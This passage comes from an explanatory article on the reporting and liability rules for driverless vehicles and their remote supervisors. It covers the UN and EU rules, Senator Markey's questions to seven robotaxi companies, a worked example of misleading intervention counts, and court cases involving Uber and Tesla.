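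UN member governments adopted a regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Countries that belong to the underlying agreement normally have six months to object, so the regulation will probably not take effect before early 2027. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system and continuously monitor performance after vehicles go on the road (UN News, 2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes the duty to report critical and significant occurrences as a regulatory feedback loop. A near miss would have to be reported only if it counted as significant.

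Remote assistance is a larger gap. A working-group document on GlobalAutoRegs lists it among the subjects the first version does not address. The group also lists in-service monitoring as needing amendment or improvement.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout the systems' lifetime. This post-market monitoring could include near misses and supervisors' mistakes. But providers must report only serious incidents to the authorities, and the Act defines these by actual harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. A provider might therefore record a near miss, such as a van stopping a metre short of a robot, without reporting it to the regulator. EU vehicle law sets separate reporting duties for driverless cars.

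| Rules | Near misses | Remote interventions | Supervisors' errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order | No | Only if there is a crash | Only if there is a crash |
| California | Some hard braking in tests; violations that police see | Mainly when a stranded car needs a driver | No routine count |
| UK Act | Depends on the regulations | Depends on the regulations | Depends on the regulations |
| UN regulation | If "significant" | Remote assistance not addressed | No specific duty known |
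| EU AI Act | Company collects data; no duty to notify | The same | Only if serious harm results |

No current rule requires a company to report a remote agent's wrong answer if there is no crash and no police officer notices. The NTSB found the wrong answer in Austin by investigating that incident.

### What seven companies told the Senate

Senator Edward J. Markey tried to fill part of this gap by sending 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. According to his office's summary of their answers, about half of Waymo's remote agents work abroad and hold local driving licences. The other companies use no overseas agents, and their agents hold American licences, except for a few at Motional whose disabilities prevent them from getting one.

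The companies also measure and tolerate different delays. May Mobility gave an average of 100 to 140 milliseconds in one direction and a worst case of 500. Nuro reported 200 milliseconds. At Motional, information took 300 milliseconds to reach the agent and 80 to return to the car. Zoox's worst case was 333 milliseconds, while Aurora gave neither an average nor a worst case. No federal standard sets a limit, and the inquiry found no research establishing what delay makes remote advice, as opposed to remote driving, dangerous.

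All seven robotaxi companies withheld how often people remotely assist their cars. According to TechDaily's *Robotaxi Companies Refuse to Reveal Remote Assistance Usage*, Waymo and May Mobility called the number confidential business information, and Tesla did not answer the question in its reply. A plausible commercial reason is that a competitor could use the number to estimate a company's staffing costs.

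### What an intervention count would show

Markey argues that the public can't judge how autonomous the cars are without knowing how often they need human help. The companies reply that their software does the driving and that agents only advise it. Both points can be true. Frequent requests for help would show that a service depends heavily on its staff, but not that it is dangerous, since a cautious car may request help it doesn't need.

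Suppose two companies each drive a million miles.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for help | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong answers that cars follow | 20 | 40 |
| Errors by cars that did not ask | 10 | 60 |
| Total errors | 30 | 100 |

Company A's cars request help ten times as often but make less than a third as many errors. If a regulator published only the first row, Company A could improve its position by making its cars request help less often, which might make them more dangerous. California had the same problem with disengagements.

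The count would still be useful for planning. Company A needs more agents and would probably have more trouble in a city-wide network failure. To judge safety as well, a regulator would need to know how long cars waited, how often agents were wrong, and how often cars failed without requesting help. The companies could supply the waiting times from their records, but would have to review samples of trips to estimate the other two.

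Confidentiality is a weak reason for keeping this information from regulators, because California's draft rules let companies mark business secrets in what they submit, and the public sees a redacted version. *Letter to NHTSA on RAOs*, from Senator Markey's office, calls for federal oversight of remote assistance operators. The office also promised a bill with "robust reporting requirements" (Senator Markey's office, 2026). If the bill required companies to report only a total, regulators would learn something about autonomy but not much about supervision.

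### Who pays when supervision fails

Courts are another source of outside feedback. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records, and a verdict can make a failure expensive enough that the company changes its behaviour. A case's effect on the company depends on who gets the blame.

Soon after the crash in Tempe, Uber settled with members of the victim's family on confidential terms. In 2019, prosecutors decided that they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The test operator was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

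Punishing a supervisor gives other supervisors a reason to put their phones away. It can't make them better at watching an uneventful road for hours, and they don't decide how many people sit in the car or whether the software can brake. Making the company that runs the robots pay gives it a reason to change shifts, staffing and monitoring, but it may also try to move the blame to supervisors by writing "the supervisor is responsible at all times" into the job description. A manufacturer can redesign the product or limit where it works, but owners may take less care if they expect the manufacturer to pay.

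A jury can divide responsibility for a crash between the driver and the manufacturer. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran through a T-junction in Florida and hit a parked car, killing a young woman and seriously injuring her boyfriend. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. Tesla argued that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's speed control, and that he alone was responsible. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found him 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

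The case shows how a lawsuit can uncover data that a company hasn't produced. Tesla had said it could not find certain records of the crash, but an expert working for the victims recovered them from the car's computer. Tesla's lawyers said the company had made mistakes but had not hidden anything deliberately.

Each case depends on its own facts, so one verdict doesn't determine what future juries will decide. Two California juries had sided with Tesla in Autopilot cases in 2023. Most lawsuits end in settlements, which often keep the evidence from other companies and the public, so the industry may learn very little even when a victim is compensated.

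### Does liability deter?

In theory, a company will pay for a safeguard if it costs less than the liability it avoids. Suppose a better driver-monitoring system costs $10 million a year and prevents one death a year, for which a court would award $30 million. If every family sued and won, installing the system would save the company $20 million a year. If only one family in five won, the expected award would be $6 million a year, and leaving the system out would be cheaper. To restore the full incentive, courts would have to award each successful family $150 million, which is one argument for punitive damages.

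Evidence from other fields is mixed on whether reducing liability makes people less safe. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found in 2004 that American states' no-fault insurance laws, which reduce drivers' liability for accidents, increased traffic deaths by about 6 percent. In 2001, David Loughran at RAND had found no clear effect of such laws on accidents. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black reported in 2022 that patient safety generally got worse after five states capped malpractice damages. But Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd estimated in 2007 that tort reforms in the United States, most of which limited liability, had reduced accidental deaths overall.

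Small aircraft offer a closer comparison, because their safety depends on both a manufacturer and a person at the controls. A 1994 law ended most manufacturers' liability for aircraft older than 18 years. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found in 2012 that aircraft became less likely to crash once they passed that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer. But these aircraft had already been built, so the study couldn't show whether liability leads manufacturers to design safer ones. It also concerns pilots, who risk their own lives, unlike remote supervisors.

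Regulators' threats can work faster than lawsuits, partly because a company that loses its permit has to stop operating. California's suspension took Cruise's driverless cars off the state's roads within weeks of the company's 2023 crash. Much later, NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for failing to report the crash fully, and the company paid another $500,000 in a settlement with prosecutors. In December 2025, California's DMV ruled that Tesla had marketed its driver-assistance systems misleadingly and threatened a 30-day suspension of its licence to sell cars. By February 2026 Tesla had stopped using the name "Autopilot" in its marketing there, and the department dropped the suspension. The Miami verdict may have contributed, but it did not require Tesla to change the name.
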